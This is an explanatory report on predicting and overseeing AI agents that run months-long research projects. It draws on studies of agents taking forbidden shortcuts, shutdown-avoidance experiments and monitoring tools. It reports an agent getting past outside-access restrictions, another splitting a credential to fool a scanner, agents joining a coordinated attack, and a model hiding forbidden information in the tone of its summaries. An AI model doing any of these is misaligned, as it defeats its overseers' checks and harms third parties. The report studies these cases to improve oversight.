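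In one route, the model first develops an ambitious long-term goal because that goal happens to go along with good performance. Once the model understands that it is in training, it starts performing well in order to protect the goal. In the other, the model understands training before it has any such goal. Training then changes its goal into one that gives it a reason to perform well, because having that reason raises its scores. Carlsmith treats both routes as possible but does not show that training takes either. The second seems to need more luck, since training has to find a change that turns an ordinary goal into an ambitious one.

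Another reply is that models often apply what they learned in training to situations that training did not cover. Thorstad describes a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys. In a new environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests, so collecting keys had changed from a means to a goal. He argues that this is much less likely in a language model, which has learned from text on nearly every subject and can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. That argument is reasonable for keys, but it is harder to say what the equivalent mistake would look like in a materials search, or whether anyone would recognise it. For example, an agent might keep expanding its database of candidates, and people might mistake this for diligence.

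The most important reply for scientific agents is that a person can give an agent a distant goal, whatever its training. The electrolyte agent's instructions are to "find a better electrolyte this year", and its scaffold repeats them every morning. A model that had only learned to do tasks that take an hour or less might now spend that hour on whatever best serves the goal for the year. It could work out that a bigger computing budget would help in the autumn and apply for one today. The model and scaffold together would then have a long goal horizon, even if the model itself had no lasting aims.

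The goal is written down where the chemist can read it, and she can add limits, such as a rule against touching other people's bookings. But Salle and colleagues found that agents' summaries lose limits like this far more often than they lose instructions about what to build. If the scaffold summarises in the same way for a year, the limits will probably disappear from the summaries before the goal does.

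Shah's objection is therefore strongest against the idea that a model has a secret long-term plan of its own, and is less reassuring about an agent that openly pursues a long-term goal someone has assigned to it. Shah says that well-aligned models will pursue instrumental goals too, because most of these are a good idea whatever the final goal is. A laboratory then needs to know whether the agent will respect limits while pursuing them.

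### Which premises have experimental support?

The best evidence on that question comes from *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), which tested ten models on seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the agent had to submit a computing job before a deadline. It could request priority in the approved way or submit the job from a more privileged account that wasn't assigned to it. In another, the agent was short of money for cloud services and could move credits from another team without the required approval. Both shortcuts resemble cancelling someone's furnace booking.

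Each task had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for 1,680 runs in total. Agents took a shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. About two thirds of these 86 runs came from two Gemini models, and 85% came from three of the seven tasks. The rules permitted the shortcut in two of the eight versions, so the 86 may include some runs in which the agent did nothing wrong.

Blocking the official procedure, so that an agent could complete the task only by taking the forbidden shortcut, had the largest effect. It raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, or about 33 extra cases in 210 runs. Telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. So at least some models can find an action that helps with their task, and are more likely to take it when nothing else will work. This supports the premise about planning. It also suggests that agents will have more reason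 to take shortcuts on long projects, because many approaches will be blocked over a year of research. An agent that met 100 such situations in a year and took the shortcut in 5% of them would do so five times.

The same results are evidence against the premise that nothing else outweighs the benefit, because the agent did not take the shortcut in about 95% of runs. Some of these agents may not have noticed the shortcut, but the official route was open in seven of the eight versions, and most models seem to prefer that route when they can use it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues add that an agent can take a shortcut without strategically planning against people's interests. It may simply be trying to finish the job and giving too little weight to the rule.

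Evidence that models try to preserve themselves is weaker. Earlier studies reported that models often sabotaged attempts to shut them down during simple maths tasks, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a follow-up that traced much of this to ambiguous instructions. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put pairs of agents in a simulation where energy was running out. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt described the situation as a game. These percentages match five and one out of six, so the sample was probably tiny. The other four models in the comparison, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, never attacked. GPT-4o's attacks probably don't reflect a stable drive, since describing the situation as a game removed most of the effect.

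In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes this kind of behaviour more common. They gave the same 76 written scenarios to versions of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points in its training. GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained reasoning about things like evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. Before preference training and the reinforcement learning that followed it, 25.0% of answers did. The rate peaked at 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8% by the end. In a larger model from the same family, it fell from 35.5% at the start to 22.4% at the end.

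For these models, more reinforcement learning did not steadily produce more instrumental reasoning. The exact rates are uncertain, because a second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on about 69% of answers overall and on only 55% at the peak, barely better than chance. The models were rewarded for solving problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, where acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown would rarely help. Training on month-long research projects, where these actions would help, could have a different effect.

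Neither study tests the premise that agents care about outcomes months away, because the tasks in *Instrumental Choices* are short and Alparslan and colleagues scored single written answers. The effect of a goal's duration is also untested. According to the shutdown calculation, an agent with a year-long goal will do more to avoid being stopped than the same agent with a week-long goal. Researchers could check this by giving one model the same opportunity to avoid being stopped under both deadlines, as long as the model did not recognise the test.

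## How predictable is an agent months into a project?

Six months into the electrolyte search, the chemist in charge might try to predict whether the agent will find a good electrolyte by the end of the year. She might also try to predict how it will run the search, such as which compounds it will make and what it will do if a supplier turns down an order. She may be fairly sure of one and know almost nothing about the other. No published study tests how well people can make such predictions over months, so the evidence comes from shorter runs, reported incidents and arithmetic.

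### Predicting the winner without the moves

Someone who plays chess against a much stronger player can be confident of losing without knowing how it will happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, calls this "Vingean uncertainty", after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge tried to write a story about a person with artificially increased intelligence, but an editor rejected it, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

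Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers were not that good at chess, so they could not predict all its moves, but they knew it would choose moves that led towards a win. As a chess program gets stronger, people become surer that it will win and less sure which move it will make next.

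A forecast of single moves also leaves out how the moves fit together. Suppose a spectator gives a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and an imaginary program called RandomBlue picks its moves at random using those probabilities. Her forecast for the next move is the same for both programs, but she should expect Deep Blue to play much better. When a move surprises her, Deep Blue has probably found something she missed, while RandomBlue has probably blundered.

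When the electrolyte agent orders an ingredient that makes no sense to the chemist, she has to decide whether it's a mistake or a good idea she doesn't yet understand. TEMPO looked like an odd choice for raising a yield, and it worked, but the agent that declared a whole class of detectors impossible after a few weak experiments was probably wrong. Her best guide may be a record of the agent's earlier surprises and how they turned out.

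The protein-engineering system SAMPLE shows a similar pattern in a laboratory. Its four agents searched differently, but all succeeded. After seeing two or three succeed, an observer could reasonably have predicted that the fourth would too, but not which sequences it would test.

### Why research is harder to predict than chess

The result is much less certain in an open-ended project than it was for SAMPLE, which had a fixed set of sequences and a number to raise. Deep Blue had a record of winning, and everyone agrees on what a win is. The agent has no record of finishing projects this long. Nobody knows whether the electrolyte the chemist wants exists, and she might change her mind about what counts as success.

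The route is harder to predict too, because each result changes the plan. Suppose every experiment either supports the agent's current idea or contradicts it, and the agent does something different in each case. After 20 experiments there are more than a million possible histories. Even with an exact copy of the agent, the chemist could not work out in advance which one will happen, because she would need to give the copy results that she won't have until the experiments are run.

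Arbital notes that Vingean uncertainty can disappear when a task is so simple and closed that people already know the best way to do it. The A-Lab's rule for trying another recipe is close to that, since anyone who reads it knows what the machine will do after a low yield. Research on an open question is much harder to predict because people don't already know the best way to do it.

The chemist can still expect the agent to seek furnace time and computing power whatever compound it is studying, because such resources are useful for most goals (instrumental convergence). She can also look for a simple description of what its actions have led to so far and expect similar results, even if she can't predict its next action.

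An agent is also hard to predict because it may behave differently even when nothing else has changed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that a strong GPT-5-based agent that operates ordinary computer programs solved about 78% of its tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. On the remaining 42% or so, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so the result of one attempt would not reliably predict the next.

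An average success rate hides this difference. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure it with a score for each task:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the others has an average success rate of 50% and a consistency of 1. An agent that solves each task half the time has the same average but a consistency of 0. The chemist could plan around the first agent once she knew which tasks it couldn't do.

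Rabanser and colleagues also score whether an agent takes similar actions in a similar order each time, because an agent can reach the same result in different ways. They accept that this variation may be welcome in creative work, but point out that it makes an agent harder to audit. Across 15 models and two sets of tasks, they found that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability.

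### A model that kept trying

An agent can pursue its goal in ways that surprise its developers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that the company had trained to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and some OpenAI staff were using it under monitoring. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way around it.

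In one case, OpenAI tested the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, this time to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model invented a method that significantly improved the result. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but it instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub, a public site. It spent about an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access, then published its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and a series of record-breaking entries used the method.

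Anyone who knew the contest could have predicted that a capable model would improve the score and try to submit the result. It was much harder to predict that the model would spend an hour trying to get past the restrictions. Earlier models had given up on submitting because they could not find a way out. An observer could easily have mistaken this for respect for the restrictions, and a forecast based on that mistake would have failed as soon as a model was capable enough to find a way out.

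OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this kind of behaviour. The company paused access to the model and used the incidents to write new evaluations. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs and added a monitor that reviews the whole run. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. After this test, it restored limited access.

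The replays did not necessarily reproduce the original behaviour, partly because of randomness and partly because OpenAI could not reconstruct the conditions exactly. So a full record of what an agent did once is not enough to predict what it will do in the same situation again.

OpenAI describes the failures candidly, but it built the model and gives no totals for hours, runs or incidents. It also writes that it saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. How reassuring this is depends on how many hours the model worked and how rare the behaviour is. By September, OpenAI had disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in AI models and planned to track such behaviour regularly, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026).

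### One event in 100,000 hours

Suppose an agent causes a serious event once in every 100,000 hours of work on average, and every hour carries the same risk. The chance of at least one event in t hours is then

P = 1 − e^(−t/100,000)

The expected number of events is t/100,000. For several agents, t is the total of all their hours.

| | Agent-hours | Expected events | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
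| A 1,000-hour test | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| One agent for 90 days | 2,160 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 100 agents for 90 days | 216,000 | 2.2 | 88% |

A developer could therefore run the test correctly, see nothing wrong, and then have about two serious events in the first three months of use. The test would have been far too short to show something this rare.

A 1,000-hour test without any events also rules out very little. The developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is no higher than about one event per 330 hours, because at that rate the test would still have about a 5% chance of showing none. That rate would mean about 650 events in 90 days across the 100 agents.

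To show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than one per 100,000 hours, the developer would need about 300,000 hours without an event. That would take one agent 34 years. It would take 100 agents about four months, which is longer than the 90 days of use that the test was supposed to approve. For comparison, Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which is 10,000 times lower than the rate in this example.

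All these figures depend on the rate being constant. If it is, 100 agents working for ten hours each are as good a test as one agent working for 1,000 hours. But there are good reasons to doubt that the rate is constant. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs. An agent in its third month has also run into more dead ends than one in its first hour, and agents in *Instrumental Choices* took forbidden shortcuts more often when the official route was blocked.

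Suppose the hourly risk of an event is proportional to how long an agent has been running, and a test of 100 ten-hour runs has a 1% chance of showing an event. Then 100 agents running for 90 days would produce about 470 events on average, compared with about two if the hourly risk were constant. The risk might also fall as an agent settles into a routine, and nobody has measured it over months.

The rate during a test can also differ from the rate in use. OpenAI writes that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use, and an agent that recognises a test may behave better during it. A new model, a new tool or a new phase of the project could also change the rate. If the electrolyte agent spends five months on calculations without incident and then gets permission to order chemicals, those months are weak evidence of how it will behave in the sixth.

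The formula also assumes that one event doesn't make another more likely. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a cybersecurity evaluation in July, even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had started the main message board they used, so their decisions to take part were linked.

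The average is misleading when events are linked. Suppose the 100 agents still cause 2.2 events on average, but the events always come in groups of 100. The chance of seeing any event in 90 days drops from 88% to about 2%. Most developers would see no events and conclude their agents were safe, while a few would see 100 at once.

### Can small tests forecast rare behaviour?

Counting failures wastes information, because an agent that behaved well once in a situation may still have a small chance of behaving badly in it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each test prompt, rather than only checking whether one answer was harmful. The prompts included requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals.

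They then looked at the riskiest prompts. They converted each prompt's chance p of producing the harmful answer to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above a given level falls roughly in a straight line as that level rises. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to estimate how risky the worst prompt would be among many more prompts.

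Forecasts about misuse that used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. This is impressive, because a small test might never show that risk directly. But a factor of ten is still wide, since an estimate of two events in 90 days could mean anything from 0.2 to 20. The method also assumes that the test prompts resemble those in real use.

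*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also made reliable forecasts for prompts outside its test set. It used 309 harmful requests, each in 25 wordings, and randomly assigned 30% of the resulting prompts to the test set and the rest to a simulated deployment. Many deployment prompts were therefore probably rewordings of test prompts. An agent in its sixth month is likely to face situations much less like the ones it was tested on.

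Both studies tested answers to prompts rather than work on long projects. A developer can sample a prompt thousands of times but can't rerun a six-month search that often. It might be practical to save the agent's state just before a difficult moment, such as a rejected order, and simulate the next hour many times. If the agent does something forbidden in 5 of 1,000 runs, a single run would almost certainly have missed it, but a real project with 200 such moments would have about a 63% chance of at least one forbidden action.

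### Do long runs produce erratic mistakes or steady ones?

How useful any forecast is also depends on whether an agent's mistakes follow a pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next.

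Suppose the right furnace temperature for a sample is 800 °C. An agent that chooses 850 °C every time has a bias of 50 and no variance, so its error is 50², or 2,500. Another agent chooses 750 °C half of the time and 850 °C the other half. Its average is 800 °C, so it has no bias, but its variance is 2,500 and its total error is the same. Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second. For multiple-choice questions, they use a version of this calculation that works with probabilities.

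Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each task. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Models reasoning longer about harder questions could partly explain this, so the researchers divided the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were substantially more erratic.

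Larger models in the Qwen3 family made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were as erratic as those of smaller models or more so, though this trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance without changing the bias. Hägele and colleagues point out that this is often impractical for an agent that acts in the world, because it can't take back its actions. The electrolyte agent could average ten temperature estimates before heating a sample, but averaging can't repair a sample it has already heated to the wrong temperature.

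Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like "industrial accidents" than consistent pursuit of a goal the AI wasn't trained to have. That conclusion goes well beyond the data. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* objects that a long argument may make more answers plausible for some questions than for others. Longer reasoning would then lead to more varied answers because of the questions rather than the model. The comparison of longer and shorter attempts does not rule this out. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the single measure mixes at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

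Because error-incoherence is variance's share of total error, it can also rise while an agent improves. If bias² falls from 30 to 2 and variance falls from 10 to 6, total error falls from 40 to 8, but error-incoherence rises from 25% to 75%. An agent with a high score could be very reliable, and the few consistent errors it still makes could be the most harmful ones.

The biggest limitation for a scientific project is that the calculation requires tasks with a right answer, such as multiple-choice questions or programs with tests, and a goal like "find a better electrolyte" has none. Hägele and colleagues also say that their tasks probably did not reward the wrong thing. Where training does, they worry that bias would dominate as models become more capable. This could easily happen when an open-ended goal is turned into a convenient number.

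Hägele and colleagues also did their research in summer 2025, so newer models may fail differently. The model in OpenAI's account stuck to one aim for an hour despite obstacles, which doesn't look incoherent. But one incident isn't enough to tell whether the behaviour came from bias or variance. OpenAI would have to repeat the situation many times and count how often the model tried to get out.

### What each kind of failure means for the forecast

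An erratic agent is hard to predict from one step to the next, but its average behaviour over many runs may be stable. Its answers are also fairly easy to check when a task can be repeated. If each run independently has a 20% chance of giving a wrong answer, two runs will both be wrong only 4% of the time. Even then they may give different wrong answers, so when two runs agree, the answer is probably right.

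Agreement between copies means much less if the agent steadily pursues a wrong aim. Two copies that both care only about conductivity will recommend the same compound and ignore that it reacts with the electrode. But once someone works out what the agent is aiming at, it becomes easier to predict than the erratic agent. The chemist could expect it to choose the compound with the highest conductivity every time.

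Whether random or consistent mistakes matter more depends on the length of the project. Suppose an agent adjusts a furnace's temperature reading every day, and each day's mistake adds to the ones before. An erratic agent is off by 2 °C each day, too high or too low at random, while a steady one is always 0.5 °C too high. Random mistakes partly cancel, so their typical total grows with the square root of the number of days, while the total of the steady mistakes grows in proportion to the number of days.

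| Days | Typical total error, erratic agent | Total error, steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 °C | 3.5 °C |
| 16 | 8 °C | 8 °C |
| 100 | 20 °C | 50 °C |

The chemist would prefer the steady agent in a one-week test but regret that choice over 100 days. So Hägele and colleagues' finding that variance makes up a growing share of errors in longer runs doesn't show that small, consistent errors are harmless over months. But some mistakes can do all their damage in a single step. If an erratic agent mixes two incompatible chemicals, no later mistake in the other direction will cancel the damage.

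To tell the two apart, the chemist could give several copies of the agent the same records and ask each to plan the next month. If the plans differ widely for no good reason, she should expect erratic behaviour and check individual steps more often. If they all favour conductivity over stability, she has probably found a steady error. If they all look sensible, she still can't rule out an aim that the agent would act on only when it had an opportunity, such as another group's unused furnace booking.

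## How can people oversee work they cannot follow step by step?

Asking a few copies of the electrolyte agent to plan the next month might take the chemist an afternoon, but checking everything the agent does would take far longer. Suppose it makes 10,000 decisions a week, counting every search, calculation, file change and instruction to a robot. At 30 seconds each, she would need 83 hours a week, which is about two full-time jobs. Thirty seconds is also too short for anything difficult, such as deciding whether a low conductivity reading came from a bad sample.

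She could check a random 1% instead, which takes 50 minutes. If the agent made one bad decision that week, she has a 1% chance of catching it. If it made the same bad decision 50 times, her chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. That drops to 22% if she recognises only half of the bad decisions she checks.

A bigger sample helps much more with repeated mistakes than with isolated ones. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 50, she would need to check about 580 decisions, which takes just under five hours. To have the same chance of catching the single bad decision, she would need to check 9,500, which takes 79 hours. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find mistakes an agent repeats, but to catch its one order for a dangerous chemical, she has to choose which decisions to examine instead of sampling at random. Software developers face the same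 problem. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), which presents an interface for overseeing coding agents, cites Passi's argument that showing people all of an agent's activity is infeasible.

### Where should the agent stop and wait?

An approval gate is a point where work stops until a person allows it to continue. Gates make the most sense before actions that are hard to undo, and there may be few enough of these for a person to check. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents built on the company's models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, the electrolyte agent would take about 80 irreversible actions a week, and the chemist would need about 13 hours to spend ten minutes on each. The share is probably higher in a laboratory, because nearly half the actions in the study were software engineering, and heating a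 powder can't be undone. But she could save time by approving similar experiments in batches.

| Gate | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Research proposals | An unsafe or unpromising direction, before it uses any furnace time | Mistakes in carrying out a good proposal; ideas the agent never proposed |
| Purchases | Ingredients for sulfides, ordered after the agent has lost the rule against making them | Dangerous uses of chemicals already in stock; a large purchase split into small ones |
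| Physical experiments | Unsafe mixtures; a batch in which every sample depends on one doubtful assumption | Problems the reviewer doesn't know about either |

The chemists in the Gemini project, for example, approved 384 experiments without noticing that nearly all of them combined two incompatible ingredients.

People who use agents seem to want checkpoints partway through the work, but not too many. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, cites earlier research in which users preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, because one early error can force a restart. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, in which 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

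For the electrolyte search, the milestones could include the choice of a new family of compounds and any decision to give up on one. Such a decision to abandon a family is easy to leave out because it involves no purchase or experiment. But the agent that rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no detector could work, made its worst mistake when deciding to give up.

### Do people read what they approve?

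An approval gate is useful only if the person approving pays attention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading a file, without close review. These actions can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Similarly, a chemist who reads every weekly report closely might never learn that the agent had cancelled another group's furnace booking.

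In the survey, developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who were not. Perhaps the heaviest users both hear about more incidents and have more requests to approve. The survey relies on self-reports, and its sample was not meant to be representative.

Anthropic has studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed.

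That is plausible, but the higher rate of interruptions doesn't show that people are catching the problems that matter. Someone who has switched off approvals has no other way to object, so she would interrupt more often even if she paid no more attention. Oversight also fell as tasks got harder, with people involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones.

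These sessions were also very short compared with a research project. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only 0.1% lasted longer than about 45 minutes. A person who interrupts work like this is probably at her desk. Nobody will watch the electrolyte agent around the clock for months, so a person can step in when needed only if something alerts her.

Sometimes the agent itself can do that. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Such questions take very little of the chemist's time, but the agent asks them only when it has doubts. If its summary no longer includes the sulfide rule, it has no reason to ask about sulfides.

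Most developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said agents reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* worried that following an agent too closely would make them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were requests for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

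### Budgets and end dates

The easiest way to restrict an agent is to limit what it can use. The chemist could allow it 30 hours of furnace time a week and a fixed sum for ingredients, and set a date on which the project stops unless someone renews it. She can enforce these limits without reading the agent's decisions if they are built into the furnace's booking system and the supplier's account. If a limit is only in the agent's instructions, the agent can lose it by leaving it out of its summaries.

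An end date also limits how long a mistake can last. Suppose the agent is equally likely to adopt a bad idea on any day, and she notices only when she reviews the project. The idea then wastes six and a half weeks on average if she reviews the project every three months, compared with one week if she reviews it every two weeks.

But a budget doesn't separate good work from bad. An agent can mix two dangerous chemicals on its first day for a few dollars. It can also run out of furnace time one experiment before a good result, and the chemist then has to decide whether adding another week would be good judgement or the same optimism that led to the last three extensions.

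### DiscoveryAgent and the research record

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) combines budgets and gates with a detailed record of the work. The system does computational research in rounds, each testing one hypothesis. Within a round, a "director" agent works without interruption, sending requests to other agents that write code, analyse data or search the literature. One budget limits the number of requests per round, and another limits the number of rounds. Between rounds, the system proposes new hypotheses, and a scientist can accept one, edit it, ask for others or write her own.

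To choose well, the scientist needs to know what happened in the earlier rounds. The system saves every request, result and version of the code, so she could in principle trace any claim to the analysis behind it. But the record is far too long to read, so she questions a separate audit agent, which can search the record but, in its usual configuration, can't change it. She might ask why the system ran a particular analysis, or which data support a claim.

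In one project, an audit agent found that the system had downloaded test data it had been told not to use, and identified the round in which this happened. The researchers restored the saved state from the end of round 5, blocked the source of the data and resumed from round 6. Without the record, they would have had to throw away the whole project or guess which results were unaffected.

The team compared steering with the system's autonomous mode on one task: building a model that predicts how mutations change what a protein does. In the autonomous mode, the system chose its own hypotheses. In the steered mode, a machine-learning scientist with experience of proteins guided it towards learning directly from measured mutations. Across 217 sets of measurements, the median correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.551 with steering and 0.531 without. The steered model did better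 on 134 of the sets.

The steered model is a slightly better predictor, and the difference is statistically significant. But there was only one run of each kind, so the comparison can't show that steering would produce a better model again with another scientist or on another attempt. Queen and colleagues also say they can't attribute the advantage to steering alone, because the runs differed in their language models and research budgets.

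The evidence for auditing is stronger. The researchers took 50 claims from a finished project and altered 25 of them to make the results look better, then asked an audit agent to find the altered ones. They scored it with F1, which reaches 1 only if the auditor flags every altered claim and no others. The best auditing model scored 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with only the written report.

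The organisation of the record also affected how well auditing worked. The same auditing model did worse on records from Kosmos, which keeps its work in separate notebooks. In one claim, the researchers had raised the data coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they found only referred to another file that held the true number.

In a small test, eight reviewers each had an hour to find errors that researchers had inserted into a paper. The four with an audit agent found 3.5 of these errors on average, and the four with only the paper and its code found 0.25. However, 19 of the 33 problems reported by the group with the agent did not match any inserted error. Some may have been real errors that the researchers didn't know about, and others may have been false alarms that someone would have to investigate.

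All the inserted errors contradicted something in the record, and records are most useful for catching errors of that kind. Queen and colleagues say that their tests do not measure whether the science is correct. If the electrolyte agent measures a badly shaped sample and reports the reading accurately, an auditor can trace the claim to the measurement and find nothing wrong.

Other errors are visible in the record, but only to someone who asks the right question. In a project on autoimmune disease, the system identified paralogs, which are genes descended from a common ancestor gene, by the first letters of their names, which do not reliably indicate shared ancestry. This error undermined the conclusion of the third round, and only a later audit exposed it. The biologist in charge compared the system to an early-stage graduate student who is competent at well-defined analyses but needs direction.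 On another project, an economist repeatedly had to correct the system when it tried to draw causal conclusions from data that could only support a description.

### Preregistration and independent repetition

The biologist also noticed that the system tended to run many statistical tests and then emphasise the ones that passed. If the electrolyte agent tests 200 ineffective additives, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, about ten additives will appear to work. A report on those ten could cite real data for every claim and still be wrong about all of them.

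Preregistration addresses this by recording each hypothesis, and preferably the planned test, before the results exist. Bisht and colleagues recommend a central repository for all AI-generated hypotheses. A reader who looked up the ten additives there would also find the other 190. A time-stamped copy of the original prediction might also have settled the argument about whether GPT-5.4 predicted that TEMPO would help.

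An agent can write hypotheses much faster than people can read them. If it registers 5,000 of them, including both "fluorine helps" and "fluorine does not help", it will always be able to point to a correct prediction. The hypotheses would need to be stored where the agent can't edit them, along with how confident it was in each and which ones it chose to test. A surprising result that nobody registered in advance may still be right, so it makes sense to register it as a new hypothesis and test it in a new experiment.

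The fresh experiment is most convincing if another laboratory does it. A second group with its own instruments and ingredients could expose a miscalibrated furnace or contaminated powder that would mislead the first laboratory every time. Repeating the experiment there would also expose any tampering with the original readings. But Bisht and colleagues point out that an attempt to make a material can take months and produce a result that itself needs interpretation. The chemist would have time to repeat the experiments for the one or two compounds she wants to announce, but not for the hundreds of results that the agent used to reach them.

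Independent laboratories can also make the same mistake. If both use X-ray diffraction to check whether tin and antimony atoms are ordered, neither will be able to tell. Station's agents and a separate group of researchers found the same pattern in subliminal learning, but it later turned out to depend on settings that both had used. Repeating an experiment also doesn't show how the first laboratory got its result. A compound can be as good as the agent reports even if the agent broke rules to find it.

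### Looking at the whole sequence

Agents can break a rule through a series of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI reports that its long-running model once tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an access credential in the model's code and blocked the attempt. The model then split the credential in two, disguised both pieces, and wrote code that rejoined them when it ran. Neither piece looked like a credential, so a check on individual actions would not have blocked them.

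The laboratory equivalent could be more mundane. If purchases above $500 need approval, the agent might place ten orders for $400 in a month. It might be trying to avoid approval, or it might just have needed those orders for its work. Either way, the chemist would want to know about the pattern, which she would see only by looking at the orders together.

OpenAI added a monitor that reviews whole runs for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. In one replayed incident that the monitor missed, the model's commands had frozen, and the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop. The command timed out before it did anything. OpenAI rated this as low severity, but the same command could have been serious on a computer that controlled a furnace.

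False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose the electrolyte agent makes 10,000 decisions in a week, five of them bad. A monitor that catches four of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 104 alarms, only four of them real. At ten minutes each, checking them would take the chemist 17 hours, and she would probably stop reading carefully after the first fifty false alarms. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor deliberately cautious and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

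A monitor also has a limited context window, so over six months it would probably have to work from summaries or selected parts of the record. If those summaries omit prohibitions as often as agents' own summaries do, both the monitor and the agent could end up no longer having the sulfide rule in context. The chemist should give the monitor the original list of rules separately.

### Can she trust the agent's written reasoning?

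Language models that reason before they act produce text that a person or a monitor can read. In the credential case, the model wrote, both in its reasoning and in comments to the user, that it was taking these steps to get around the scanner. This happened in 2026 with one of the most capable models of its time, so reading the reasoning is worthwhile.

It is much less safe to conclude that an agent has done nothing wrong because its reasoning looks innocent. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to review made-up loan applications. The model first had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based on the rewritten text alone. A monitor read everything the model wrote and penalised any mention of nationality. But the researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while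 the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet its decisions depended on nationality. It had learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant, who should be accepted in this data, as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an English applicant with identical finances, it warned of very little disposable income. A person reading either summary would have found nothing suspicious.

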